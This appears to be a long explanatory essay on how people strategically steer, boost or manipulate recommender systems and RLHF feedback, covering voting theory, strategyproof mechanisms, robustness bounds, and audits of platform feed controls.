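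One respondent in the survey of TikTok users does something like this, watching videos in the "correct" category to the end, even uninteresting ones, and skipping anything in the wrong categories. But the survey didn't compare minorities with majorities, so the prediction that minorities exaggerate more remains untested.

The paper proposes three remedies, and each has a cost in the music example:

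- **Giving the minority extra weight.** If the service acts as though 60% of new listeners were folk fans, they no longer need to skip pop to be recognised. But until it learns more, it will also give folk to the 60 listeners who don't want it. A smaller adjustment would do less harm and less good.
- **Ignoring clicks on mainstream content.** This is the promise discussed earlier. Its drawback is that the service can't recognise folk fans until they hear a folk song. In the survey, 28 people said they would watch more widely in a private mode that didn't record their behaviour, and 14 said they would change nothing because their recommendations would become less personal.
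- **Changing what new users see first.** One folk song would tell the two groups apart, at the price of playing 60 people a song they probably won't like.

Changing the first few songs looks best here, because the cost is small and nobody has to trust a promise about which clicks count.

### Boosting something for other people

People also steer to change what others see. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people had done this. Twenty had interacted with something so that it would reach more people, 20 had avoided interacting so that it would reach fewer, and some had done both. Of those who interacted, 16 wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or morally supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Of those who avoided interacting, eight wanted to limit content they considered harmful, such as misinformation,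 and seven mentioned politics.

So a withheld click can mean "other people shouldn't see this", which Ana's, Ben's and Carla's don't. A literal learner will treat the withheld click as a fact about the person's own taste.

Boosting is sometimes organised. Readers on TikTok, for example, have deliberately engaged with books by marginalised authors because they believed the algorithm was suppressing them. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a majority can help a minority in this way if certain conditions hold:

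1. Without the boost, the service would keep the majority's patterns but drop the minority's.
2. The people the boost is meant to help like only the boosted item.
3. The boosters rate it lower than their own favourites.
4. The boost is large enough, and the boosters' own tastes aren't too concentrated on the same popular items.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose there are nine popular films, each with ten fans who rate it 1 and like nothing else. Four more people like only a niche film, and the service keeps only patterns stronger than 2.5. Nine fans of the popular films decide to boost the niche film. The table shows the results I calculated.

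| Boosters | Their rating of the niche film | Weakest pattern in the ratings | What the four niche fans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2.00 | A popular film |
| One fan of each popular film | 0.4 | 2.27 | A popular film |
| One fan of each popular film | 0.8 | 2.73 | The niche film |
| One fan of each popular film | 1.2 | 2.91 | The niche film, but so do the boosters |
| Nine fans of the same popular film | 0.8 | 1.64 | That popular film |

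When all the boosters of a niche film also like one other film, their ratings make the niche film look like something that fans of that other film enjoy. The weakest pattern in the ratings becomes weaker than if nobody had tried to help. Boosters with varied tastes avoid this because the niche film is the main thing they have in common.

In the successful case, nine people misreport their tastes, and the result is better than if they had been honest, because the four niche fans get the film they want and everyone else gets the same film as before. Discounting the nine false ratings to zero would take the niche film away again. An operator who wants people to get what they like therefore shouldn't correct a rating just because it is untrue.

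The model leaves out some drawbacks of boosting, though. It counts only how much people like what the service recommends to them, so it ignores the time boosters spend on a film they don't care for. It also gives each person only one recommendation. With two, the nine boosters would find the niche film in second place. The boost also does nothing for fans of any other niche film.

Fedorova and colleagues point out that boosting can benefit the platform even when the boosters intend it as a protest. A platform that values total engagement gains directly from their extra activity, and one that values accurate recommendations gains because it serves the minority better.

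### The Goodreads simulation

Fedorova and colleagues tested whether boosting could work under less tidy conditions, using records from Goodreads, a site where readers keep "shelves" of books they have read or plan to read. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 readers. Given a reader's recent history and four young-adult books from 2015, the model had to pick the two that the reader had shelved.

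The researchers then chose ten books by less popular authors and simulated a campaign to boost them. They altered the records of a random 80% of readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. In each record, they replaced one shelved book with one of the ten, and added one, three or seven older books by the ten authors. They trained a new model on each version of the data.

The main test covered readers who had shelved one of the ten books, and compared these books with others by the 100 authors with the most reader activity. The paper's results for the ten authors add up to 149 cases. The original model recommended the boosted book in 47 of them, or 32%. With one older book added to each altered record, the new model recommended it in 145, or 97%. Adding three or seven older books worked no better.

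Recommendations became less accurate for other readers. Among all 21,310 readers in the general test, the share for whom the model got both books right fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%, or roughly 380 to 620 fewer people. Fedorova and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, because the share with at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. By a simple count, however, more readers lost a good recommendation than gained one. The two tests used different alternatives, and some of the fall may be chance variation between training runs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The gains also arguably matter more, because readers who lost one good recommendation usually kept the other, while fans of some of the ten authors had almost never been offered the book they wanted.

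The campaign was also unrealistically large. Only 20 of the 100 people in the survey had ever interacted with something to promote it to others, let alone taken part in the same campaign. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but didn't test any.

### How far hostile ratings can reach

The same method can serve worse purposes. Boutilier and colleagues mention fans who spam a service to promote a favourite musician, and people who post glowing reviews to get it to recommend a product. A seller can create many accounts, have each rate ordinary products as an honest customer would, and add a high rating for the seller's own product. In the data, these accounts look much like those of the nine film fans.

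Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, prove a limit on the damage for a class of methods they call linear. The predictions of a linear method are a weighted mixture of what it would predict from the honest data alone and from the manipulated data alone. If r is the manipulated share of the data and n is the number of products a person has rated, then on a scale from 0 to 1

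average distortion ≤ √[ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2n]

The average here is a root mean square over the products the person has rated. If 10% of the data are manipulated, the bound is about 0.05 after 21 ratings. A service that is normally right 80% of the time about whether people will like something would then still be right at least 75% of the time. If half the data are manipulated, it takes 139 ratings to reach the same bound. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know everything about the method and the honest data.

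Distortion shrinks because each new rating is evidence about which part of the mixture fits the person. Suppose the honest data predict a person's ratings correctly 80% of the time, the manipulated data do so 50% of the time, and the manipulated data start with a weight of 10%. After ten ratings, of which the honest data predicted eight correctly, the odds in favour of the honest data rise by a factor of (0.8/0.5)⁸ × (0.2/0.5)², or about 6.9. The weight of the manipulated data falls to 1.6%.

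Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the ratings of the most similar people, lack this protection. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which manipulators supply half the data by duplicating every honest record and filling the gaps in the copies with false ratings. The false records match a person's ratings as well as the honest ones do, so the distortion stays at 0.24 however many items the person rates. When they added fake profiles to real Netflix ratings, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the bound, while two methods of the kind they recommend stayed below it.

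The guarantee covers average distortion, not the distortion for any particular product. With 10% of the data manipulated, the same inequality allows a single prediction to move by up to 0.23, provided the others hardly change. A seller promoting one product needs only one such change. Manipulators once got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide. A service could make that recommendation even with very low average distortion.

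The bound also measures distance from the predictions that honest data would have produced, which aren't always good. For the four niche fans, honest data produced a prediction of no interest in the only film they like. The boost that helped them therefore counts as distortion under this bound, and a method that resisted the boost perfectly would leave them with a film they don't want.

### Limiting one person's influence on other feeds

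One compromise is to follow people's steering in their own feeds but limit how much it affects anyone else's. Ana would keep her 25% gossip, and a seller with 1,000 accounts would have less influence on what other customers see.

Since the service can't tell which clicks are steered, it has to limit the influence of everything a person does. A cap on each account's influence would also do little for Eva. One person among 100 changes her first feed by only 0.3 percentage points, well below any sensible cap. Her feed changes because many people steer the same way, and to prevent that the service would have to limit the influence of whole groups.

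Limits on groups may silence minorities. In the film example, suppose the service detects that the nine boosters' ratings are out of character, and counts their ratings of the niche film as 0.4 instead of 0.8 when predicting for others. The weakest pattern falls from 2.73 to 2.27, and the service again recommends a popular film to the four niche fans.

Limits based on reputation can also weaken the influence of people with unusual taste. Yan and Van Roy describe a proposal in which people gain influence when later evidence about a product's quality supports their ratings. Suppose 10% of a service's data come from manipulators, all with new accounts, and the service gives new accounts a quarter of the normal weight. The manipulated share falls to about 3%, and the bound after 21 ratings falls from 0.05 to 0.026. But if the four niche fans are also new, the strength of their pattern falls from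 2 to 1. Their influence may not grow with time either. If the service judges a film's quality by whether most people like it, people with unusual taste can gain influence only by rating films they care less about.

The compromise also gives the boosters the opposite of what they want. They want the niche film to reach other people without appearing in their own feeds, but the compromise follows their behaviour in their own feeds and limits its effect on other people's.

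A better test of influence is whether the people it reaches are glad of the result. The service can treat a boost as a suggestion, show the item to a small number of people, and extend it to others like them only if they respond well, so it doesn't have to decide whether the boosters were sincere. The niche film's four fans would welcome it, but nobody would welcome a seller's unwanted product. The service should exclude the boosters' own responses and watch for fake accounts among the people it samples.

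How the operator chooses those people matters. The film service has 94 users, and a random sample of 20 would miss all four niche fans 38% of the time. The operator would then wrongly conclude that nobody wants the film. It makes more sense to sample mostly from people for whom the service predicts little interest in anything, since those predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

This test wouldn't settle what to do for Eva, because her clicks on a few gossip clips would mostly measure temptation. A recommender can reasonably base her first feed on the habits of similar viewers, as long as her own choices soon outweigh them. If the average of 100 people counted as ten observations, for example, her own record would outweigh it after 11 clips of each kind.

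## Choosing one outcome for several people

A service that pools people's data still gives each person a separate feed, but some systems produce only one result for everybody, such as a living-room television, a team's shared assistant, or a language model that a company trains on many people's ratings. The common-payoff argument for trusting one person's steering fails when people want different things from the same system, because one person can gain by misreporting while another loses.

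### Averages and medians

Finn, Grace and Hugo share a television with a service that chooses programmes for them. Finn wants 20% news, Grace 40% and Hugo 50%. If the service asks them and takes the average, they get 36.7% news. But if Hugo claims to want 90%, the average becomes (20 + 40 + 90)/3, or 50%, which is what he wants. The result is 13.3 percentage points closer to Hugo's wish, 13.3 points further from Finn's and 6.7 points further from Grace's.

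The others can exaggerate too. If claims must lie between 0% and 100%, Finn will claim 0% and Hugo 100%, and Grace must claim 20% to get the 40% she wants. Then none of them can do better by changing only their own claim. They end up with a reasonable amount of news, but a learner that believed the claims would be wrong about what all three want.

Using the median, or middle claim, removes the reason to exaggerate. With honest claims the median is 40%, which is what Grace wants. Hugo wants more news than that, but he can move the median only by claiming less than 40%, which would lower it, and Finn, who wants less news, can move it only by claiming more than 40%, which would raise it.

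The service could also pick one of the three at random each evening and follow that person's claim.

| Rule | News if all are honest | News if Hugo claims 90% | Total distance from the three honest wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36.7% | 50% | 33.3 points |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 30 points |
| Random person each evening | 36.7% on average | 50% on average | 40 points on average |

Under the random rule, Hugo has no reason to lie if he judges each evening separately. His claim counts only on his own evenings, and if he lied, those evenings would be 90% news, which is more news than he wants. But if he cares only about the share of news over a whole month, taking turns has the same effect as averaging, so lying helps him again.

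The median has drawbacks too. It ignores how strongly people feel, so the result would still be 40% if Finn found news so distressing that he wanted none. It is also hard to extend to several categories. If Finn wants only cartoons, Grace only sport and Hugo only news, the median for each category is 0%. Some rules fix this by adding fictitious votes, and they are strategyproof at least when people judge a division by its total distance from the one they want.

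### Why the median is an exception

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, then either one person is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

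Each condition is necessary. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. If the rule can use chance, choosing a random person's favourite is also strategyproof. The median is strategyproof because it doesn't have to handle every possible ranking, only *single-peaked* preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, each person has a favourite point, and options get worse for that person the further they are from it in either direction.

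Suppose instead that Finn likes 20% best but prefers 50% to 40%, because he wants either a few headlines or a proper news hour. If everyone is honest, the median is 40%, his least favourite of the three. If he claims 50%, the median rises to 50%, which he prefers. An operator should therefore check that people dislike results more the further they are from their favourite before promising them that honesty is in their interest.

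### Learning from choices that cost something

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to one robot that helps several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about their own. In the version the researchers study most closely, people first do some work for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for all of them. Gibbard's later work on rules that use chance implies that, if people care only about what the robot does, the only rules that never reward misrepresentation are those that let one person choose, those that limit the robot to two possible results, and random mixtures of these.

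Their way out is to learn from acts that matter to the people who perform them. A person's total payoff is

β × (payoff from their own act) + (payoff from what the robot then does)

where β is the importance of the first part relative to the second. In the simplest case, each person makes one choice and all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M. Acting against your own preference then costs at least β, and the most you can gain from the robot is M. If β is greater than M, honesty is best under any rule whatever. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement "collegial".

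The television service could do something similar by ignoring claims and averaging what the three watch on their own phones. To get one more point of news on the shared screen, Hugo would have to add three unwanted points to his phone. If a point on the phone matters to him more than a third as much as a point on the television, exaggerating would leave him worse off. The general bound is much stricter because it has to hold for every rule, including those where a tiny change in behaviour flips the result.

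Smaller losses still help. Fickinger and colleagues find that when three people vote on three options, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts from a third to a ninth the proportion of possible preferences for which someone's best vote depends on the other votes. But in their simulation of two people and a robot on a grid, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. People usually want a machine's help because it can do far more than they can, as in the paperclip example, where the robot's output was worth about 50 times the person's own. The condition is therefore hardest to meet where a misleading act does the most damage.

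Honest choices also reveal too little. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves, so a robot that sees only their choices never learns that the middle option is a good compromise. They propose letting each person choose repeatedly and rewarding only choices that person hasn't made before, which reveals the whole ranking. The robot then picks an option at random, usually favouring those that people chose early. In this example it would pick the compromise only about 30% of the time.

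They also discuss Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day. They suggest this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive remarks have consequences. That is probably right about the pranksters, but they would be deterred by being seen, not by having to act against their own preferences. Being seen is also why Carla withholds clicks, so a learner that relied on this deterrent would get less honest information from her.

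### Raters with their own aims

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a scoring model to their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. When raters disagree, fitting one scoring model to all their choices is a form of voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with complete data and a flexible enough scoring model, the usual method ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

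The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five put C last. Across all the pairwise comparisons, A wins eight times, B seven times and C never. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A below C, A wins only six times and B comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends considering rules that are harder to manipulate, modelling disagreement explicitly and asking raters for richer feedback.

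*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for raters who disagree have the same weakness. In one of its examples, to which I have added concrete labels, one rater values only brevity and the other only evidence. The first answer scores 1/2 on both qualities, and the second scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on evidence. A method that maximises the total payoff picks the first answer, which is worth 1/2 to each rater. If the first rater pretends to dislike evidence as much as the second rater likes it, the method picks the second answer. The first rater's payoff then rises to 3/4, the second rater's falls to 0, and the total drops from 1 to 3/4.

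In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost worthless to everyone by pretending to care about a quality that nobody values but that happens to accompany the answer this rater wants. Strict protection against this can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total for k raters. The proof models training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A method that always follows one of ten raters may choose an answer that is worthless to the other nine, even if all ten would have been almost equally happy with another.

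Their own method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median for every quality, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. It is only approximately strategyproof. A rater may still gain by lying, but the upper limit on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The method also assumes that a model can combine the qualities freely, which is doubtful for brevity and thoroughness. They prove that the result approaches the highest total value across raters as raters and comparisons increase, but this requires the median opinion to approach the average. Suppose 60% of raters value jokes at −0.1 and 40% value them at 1. The average is 0.34, so jokes would raise the total, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are.

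### What resistance to misreporting costs

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF rewards people for exaggerating their preferences. A rater who slightly prefers one kind of answer might choose it 60% of the time, while another rater chooses it 10% of the time. A model that follows their pooled choices gives that kind of answer 35% of the time. The first rater can raise this to 55% by always choosing it.

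If all raters always choose the side they prefer, RLHF becomes strategyproof, because nobody can exaggerate any further and choosing the other side would only hurt them. If each rater also has the same influence on every question, RLHF has the same average effect as following the choice of a rater drawn at random for each question. This is consistent with the 1/k limit, whose worst case has many possible answers to one question. Here each vote is between two answers, and the model assumes that the benefits from different questions add up.

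Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much such a random draw would lose on four sets of real choices, as a percentage of the best achievable improvement over tossing a coin.

| Choices about | Loss from the random draw | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
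| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The more people agree, the less it matters whom the rule picks. The food data come from only 19 people, and the language-model data from 2,387. In theory the loss can be almost total if a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. None of these data sets showed that pattern.

These figures measure the loss under one strategyproof rule, and other strategyproof rules can lose less. Suppose 80 people in 100 prefer one answer and all care equally. Always giving that answer pleases 60 more people than it displeases. Letting a randomly drawn person decide gives the other answer a fifth of the time, which cuts the average advantage to 36. A majority vote on each question keeps the full 60 and is also strategyproof, by Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem. But it can choose the worse answer overall when the other 20 people care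 much more than the 80 do, because no rule that counts only how many people are on each side can account for how much they care.

Some situations allow other protections. If a navigation app asks drivers whether a road is congested, it can later check their answers against road sensors. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that giving more weight to people who have been accurate can make honest reporting their best strategy. In their model, the average loss compared with following the most accurate person shrinks towards zero over time, whereas with the median it does not. But no sensor can check whether Hugo really wants 50% news. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows that payments can also work, even when people only make simple comparisons. Such mechanisms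 charge people for the loss their reports cause others, so they are less suitable for a household than for an auction.

### Which wish a truthful report expresses

A strategyproof rule removes the gain from exaggeration, but it doesn't distinguish truthful reports of impulses from truthful reports of aspirations. Suppose Ana shares a screen with two friends who want 30% and 60% gossip. She could sincerely report either the 25% she endorses or the 67% that her impulses would produce. The median is 30% with the first report and 60% with the second.

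The definition of strategyproofness doesn't help because it assumes, as the definition of a κ-trustworthy algorithm does, that each person has only one true preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, give every rater a single true set of values. Somebody has to decide which of Ana's wishes is the true one before the other can count as a misreport. The same applies to a rater who immediately picks a flattering answer but would prefer the blunt one on reflection.

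Learning from acts that require some sacrifice also favors one of the two wishes. It works by making people do whatever is most rewarding for them at the time, and for Ana at nine in the evening that may well be opening the gossip clip. A high enough β would stop Hugo from faking an interest in news, but it would also stop Ana from steering.

### Whether one person's selves can vote

One possible answer is to treat Ana as two people, an impulsive one who wants 67% gossip and a reflective one who wants 25%. Much like Finn and Hugo, they share a feed, disagree about it and can each act to change it. Averaging their preferences would give 46% but reward each self for exaggerating, so perhaps the operator should use the median.

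With two voters, though, there is no single middle claim, so the operator has to add a vote of its own. If that vote is anywhere between 25% and 67%, it becomes the result. The operator could instead look for more selves, but unlike housemates, selves can't be counted without first deciding who ought to win. For example, if tired Ana and bored Ana each get a vote and both want 67%, reflective Ana loses.

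Ana's 20% click rate results from the struggle between her impulsive and reflective selves, so it doesn't directly measure what either one prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with groups. With one comparison per rater, a learner can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people who are evenly and strongly divided. With two comparisons per rater it can, under mild conditions, because it knows which answers came from the same person. But the learner doesn't know which of Ana's selves made each click. It could guess from the time of day, but her reflective self often prevails late at night, and her impulsive self can change the settings on a Sunday afternoon.

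Having to give something up can deter a person from faking a preference, but it doesn't work that way between two selves within one person. Hugo is deterred from faking an interest in news because he has to watch it himself. When Ana's reflective self refuses a clip, the loss falls on the self that wanted to watch it, so the reflective self isn't deterred from faking. Her refusal is evidence of how much she wants a different feed only if we treat her as one person, who gave up something she would have enjoyed.

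People also have less authority over each other's preferences than over their own. Carla's relatives may wish she didn't like gossip, but that gives them little claim over what she watches alone. Ana's wish not to be moved by her own temptation counts for much more, according to the accounts of divided selves discussed earlier. Fairness also matters less within one person than between people. If Finn loses every vote, nobody compensates him, but if Ana misses a clip tonight, she is also the one who benefits next week from getting the feed she wanted.

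The comparison works best when the selves want things at different times and neither objects to the other. The listener who wants calm music at work and a distracting singer afterwards can have each in turn. But when Ana shares a screen with her friends, giving each of her selves a vote would let her outvote a friend who has only one opinion. She should settle on one number first and then vote once, like everybody else.

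## Asking people directly what they want to see

Once Ana has decided how much gossip she wants, the obvious step is to let her tell the service. If she could ask for 25% gossip and get it, she wouldn't have to refuse clips she enjoys, and the operator wouldn't have to guess why she refuses them. For requests to replace steering, they have to change the feed at least as reliably as withheld clicks do, and the service has to keep following them on evenings when her clicks contradict them.

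### What platforms offered by late 2026

On October 13, 2026, Facebook started letting people describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. These requests apply to the main feed and to Reels, Facebook's short videos, and take effect immediately, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. After someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Facebook's owner, Meta, combines written requests with its existing signals, such as clicks, as Trattner (2026) points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* People can also add topics to the list of interests Facebook has compiled from their activity. An added topic gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

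Instagram, which Meta also owns, extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't use these controls to get more posts from accounts they follow. For that they have to switch to a separate feed. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, includes a chronological feed of followed accounts and another of favourites. Some settings directly change what people see, such as hiding posts that contain certain words or snoozing suggested posts for 30 days. Others are only hints, such as "Not interested", which "informs our recommendation systems".

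Substack, a publishing platform with a social feed, added feed settings on October 14. In *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026), the company describes dials for more or less video, audio or long writing, a way to mute keywords, and topic settings that let people snooze politics for a week. It doesn't mention whether a reader's clicks still affect the feed. TikTok also has topic controls, but Trattner notes that they don't eliminate a subject.

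None of these companies describes a way for users to request a particular share of one kind of content, which is what Ana wants. European law doesn't require one either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Ana could therefore get a feed that isn't based on her clicks, but it wouldn't reflect her taste in documentaries either.

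### Whether the buttons work

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used YouTube data from 22,722 volunteers to calculate what share of unwanted recommendations each control prevented. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12%, and "not interested" 11%. "Not interested", the least effective, is the button closest to what Ana wants to say. Unwanted recommendations also came back over time.

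Mozilla surveyed 2,757 participants, and 39.3% thought YouTube's controls had no effect at all, DataEthics.eu reports. Some people who had tried the controls went back to managing what YouTube could learn about them. According to Engadget, they watched videos while logged out or through a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from.

A more recent audit of TikTok found stronger effects. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts and had the copies react differently to the next 200 videos. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% (about ten videos per account) for copies that pressed the "Not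 Interested" button.

In the main experiment, accounts using the button watched each video on the topic before marking it, so their behaviour contradicted their request. They still saw significantly fewer such videos than the skipping accounts in 10 of 15 runs, and the two methods worked about equally well in the other five. TikTok evidently gives the button a good deal of weight, but people have to find it in the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

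Some of the accounts then stopped objecting and started watching the topic again. Those that had been skipping videos saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept objecting in 11 of 15 runs, and those that had been using the button did in 5 of 15. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Whether it is a fault depends on the viewer. Someone who has taken up cooking again will be glad to see the videos return, but for Ana, watching them on a few tired evenings would cancel a request she still stands by.

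The two audits differ in platform and date, so they don't necessarily conflict. The automated accounts were also more consistent than people are. They objected to every video they identified as being on the topic, and never liked a post, followed anyone or developed a new interest.

### How a written request can enter the ranking

A button says little about what was wrong with a post, while a sentence can be as specific as the person likes. The difficulty is that a recommender scores individual items, and a sentence may apply to thousands of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a solution for films:

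1. A language model reads a made-up request and a description of a film, and scores how well the film fits. The researchers generated 220,000 such examples.
2. They train a faster model to reproduce these scores. It converts each request into one list of numbers and each film into another, so that multiplying the two lists together gives approximately the language model's score.
3. The service stores the lists for all its films in advance.
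4. When somebody writes a request, the service computes one new list, and compares it with the stored ones.
5. It multiplies each film's fit by a weight, and adds the result to the film's usual score, which depends on predicted clicks, ratings and so on.

Because the comparison takes little compute, the service can apply the request to its whole catalogue. If the request only reordered the few hundred candidates already selected for Ana, it couldn't help her when they included hardly any documentaries.

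The method can't reliably give Ana a particular mix of clips. Suppose the usual score is her chance of clicking on impulse, 0.8 for a gossip clip and 0.4 for a documentary. She asks for less gossip and more documentaries, so gossip gets a fit of 0 and documentaries get 1. If the weight on fit is 0.3, documentaries score 0.7 and every gossip clip still ranks above them. If it is 0.5, they score 0.9 and every documentary ranks above the gossip. No weight produces a feed that is a quarter gossip. Real clips vary more than this, so she would get some mixture, but it would match the one she wants only by chance. Carroll and colleagues leave requests for a particular mix to future work. An operator could handle them in the last stage of ranking, when it adjusts the order of the scored items.

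Carroll and colleagues tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each user spent eight minutes searching for films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. The first four rows of the table are ratings out of seven.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
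| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 (no significant difference) |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% (no significant difference) |
| Films they had already watched | 15% | 5% |

These are good results for a search tool but weaker evidence about overruling a person's habits, because nobody used the system long enough to ask for one thing and click on another. The recommendations also depended almost entirely on the request. The researchers combined two rankings, one by fit with the request and one by the usual score, and gave fit a weight of 0.995. If the usual score had the remaining 0.005, moving up one place in the ranking by fit counted as much as moving up 199 places in the ranking by usual score. The participants were also mostly film enthusiasts, who may be better than most people at describing what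 they like.

### What no amount of clicking can reach

A request can sometimes produce a feed that no pattern of clicks would. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines an item as reachable for a person if some permitted change to their ratings would make the system recommend it.

Many recommenders describe each person and each item with a list of numbers, and multiply the two lists to predict a rating. Suppose the numbers for a documentary about celebrities are exactly halfway between those for a gossip clip and an ordinary documentary. Its predicted rating is then always the average of the other two. If Ana's behaviour leads the recommender to predict a 4 for the gossip clip and a 2 for the ordinary documentary, the celebrity documentary gets a 3. If she changes her behaviour so that those two ratings swap, it still gets a 3. An average can't exceed the larger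 of two numbers, so a service that shows only its top recommendation will never show her the celebrity documentary, even though it might suit her better than the other two.

Dean and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that make a single recommendation. No user can reach an item that is, in this sense, a mixture of other items. Longer lists of recommendations and more detailed descriptions make more items reachable. In a test with 10,681 films, they could confirm that about 60% were available to people with short histories when the system described each film with 16 numbers, and about 99% when it used 256 or 512. The unavailable films tended to be the less popular ones.

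More detailed descriptions also demand more of the person. Dean and colleagues can guarantee full control only to someone who can change at least as many sufficiently different ratings as a description has numbers, which could mean 512 films. When people could react only to five new films, random films gave them slightly more control than the five with the highest predicted ratings, so a few random items in a feed can help people change what they are recommended.

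Adding written requests can give a person more control over recommendations than filters alone. In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues had a language model try to make one person's film recommendations resemble another's. It started with the best filters, then wrote up to three requests, checking the results after each one. The requests removed between 30% and about 45% of the difference that remained after filtering. The language model could see the recommendations it was trying to match, which made its task easier than Ana's.

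On Ana's service, clicks can produce any share of gossip from 0% to 100%, so asking for the share they want would save Ana and Ben trouble but wouldn't give them anything they couldn't already get. Carla needs an explicit control if she wants gossip on her phone but none on the home screen her family sees, because the service builds both from one record and no pattern of clicks can separate them.

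### When the request and the clicks disagree

Suppose all three make requests, trust the service and start clicking on impulse. Their clicks imply 67% gossip. Ana asked for 25%, Ben for 40%, and Carla for none on the shared screen. If the operator takes a weighted average of each person's request and clicks, they get the following shares of gossip.

| Weight on the request | Ana | Ben | Carla's shared screen |
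|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 46% | 53% | 33% |
| Nine tenths | 29% | 43% | 7% |
| All | 25% | 40% | 0% |

A compromise between requests and clicks rewards people for exaggerating their requests. If the request gets half the weight, Ben has to ask for 13% gossip to get the 40% he wants. Ana can't get 25%, because even a request for no gossip leaves her with 33%, so she has to start refusing clips again. Carla's family would probably notice even 7%. It works better to use the request to set the share of gossip, and clicks to choose which gossip clips and which documentaries fill the feed. Ana's clicks then can't raise her share of gossip, so she no longer has to withhold them to keep it down.

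The operator also has to decide how long a request lasts. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons changed ranking scores only temporarily, according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. For Ana, a request that lapses without warning could be worse than no control. Once she trusts the request to work, she stops steering, and her record fills up with impulsive clicks. If the request lapses after 30 days, her feed jumps from 25% gossip to 67%, whereas it would have stayed at 25% if she had never used the control. If Carla's request lapsed, she would have an awkward evening with her family. Expiry suits people who are tired of a topic for now, as Ben might be after a month of one scandal.

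Trattner argues that people should know whether they are reducing, pausing or excluding a topic when they make the choice, and that a pause should last for its stated period even if they read a related article in the meantime. A softer "show less" could still adapt to later behaviour. Clicks also go out of date. Trattner imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. The earlier clicks no longer apply, even though they were neither impulsive nor strategic.

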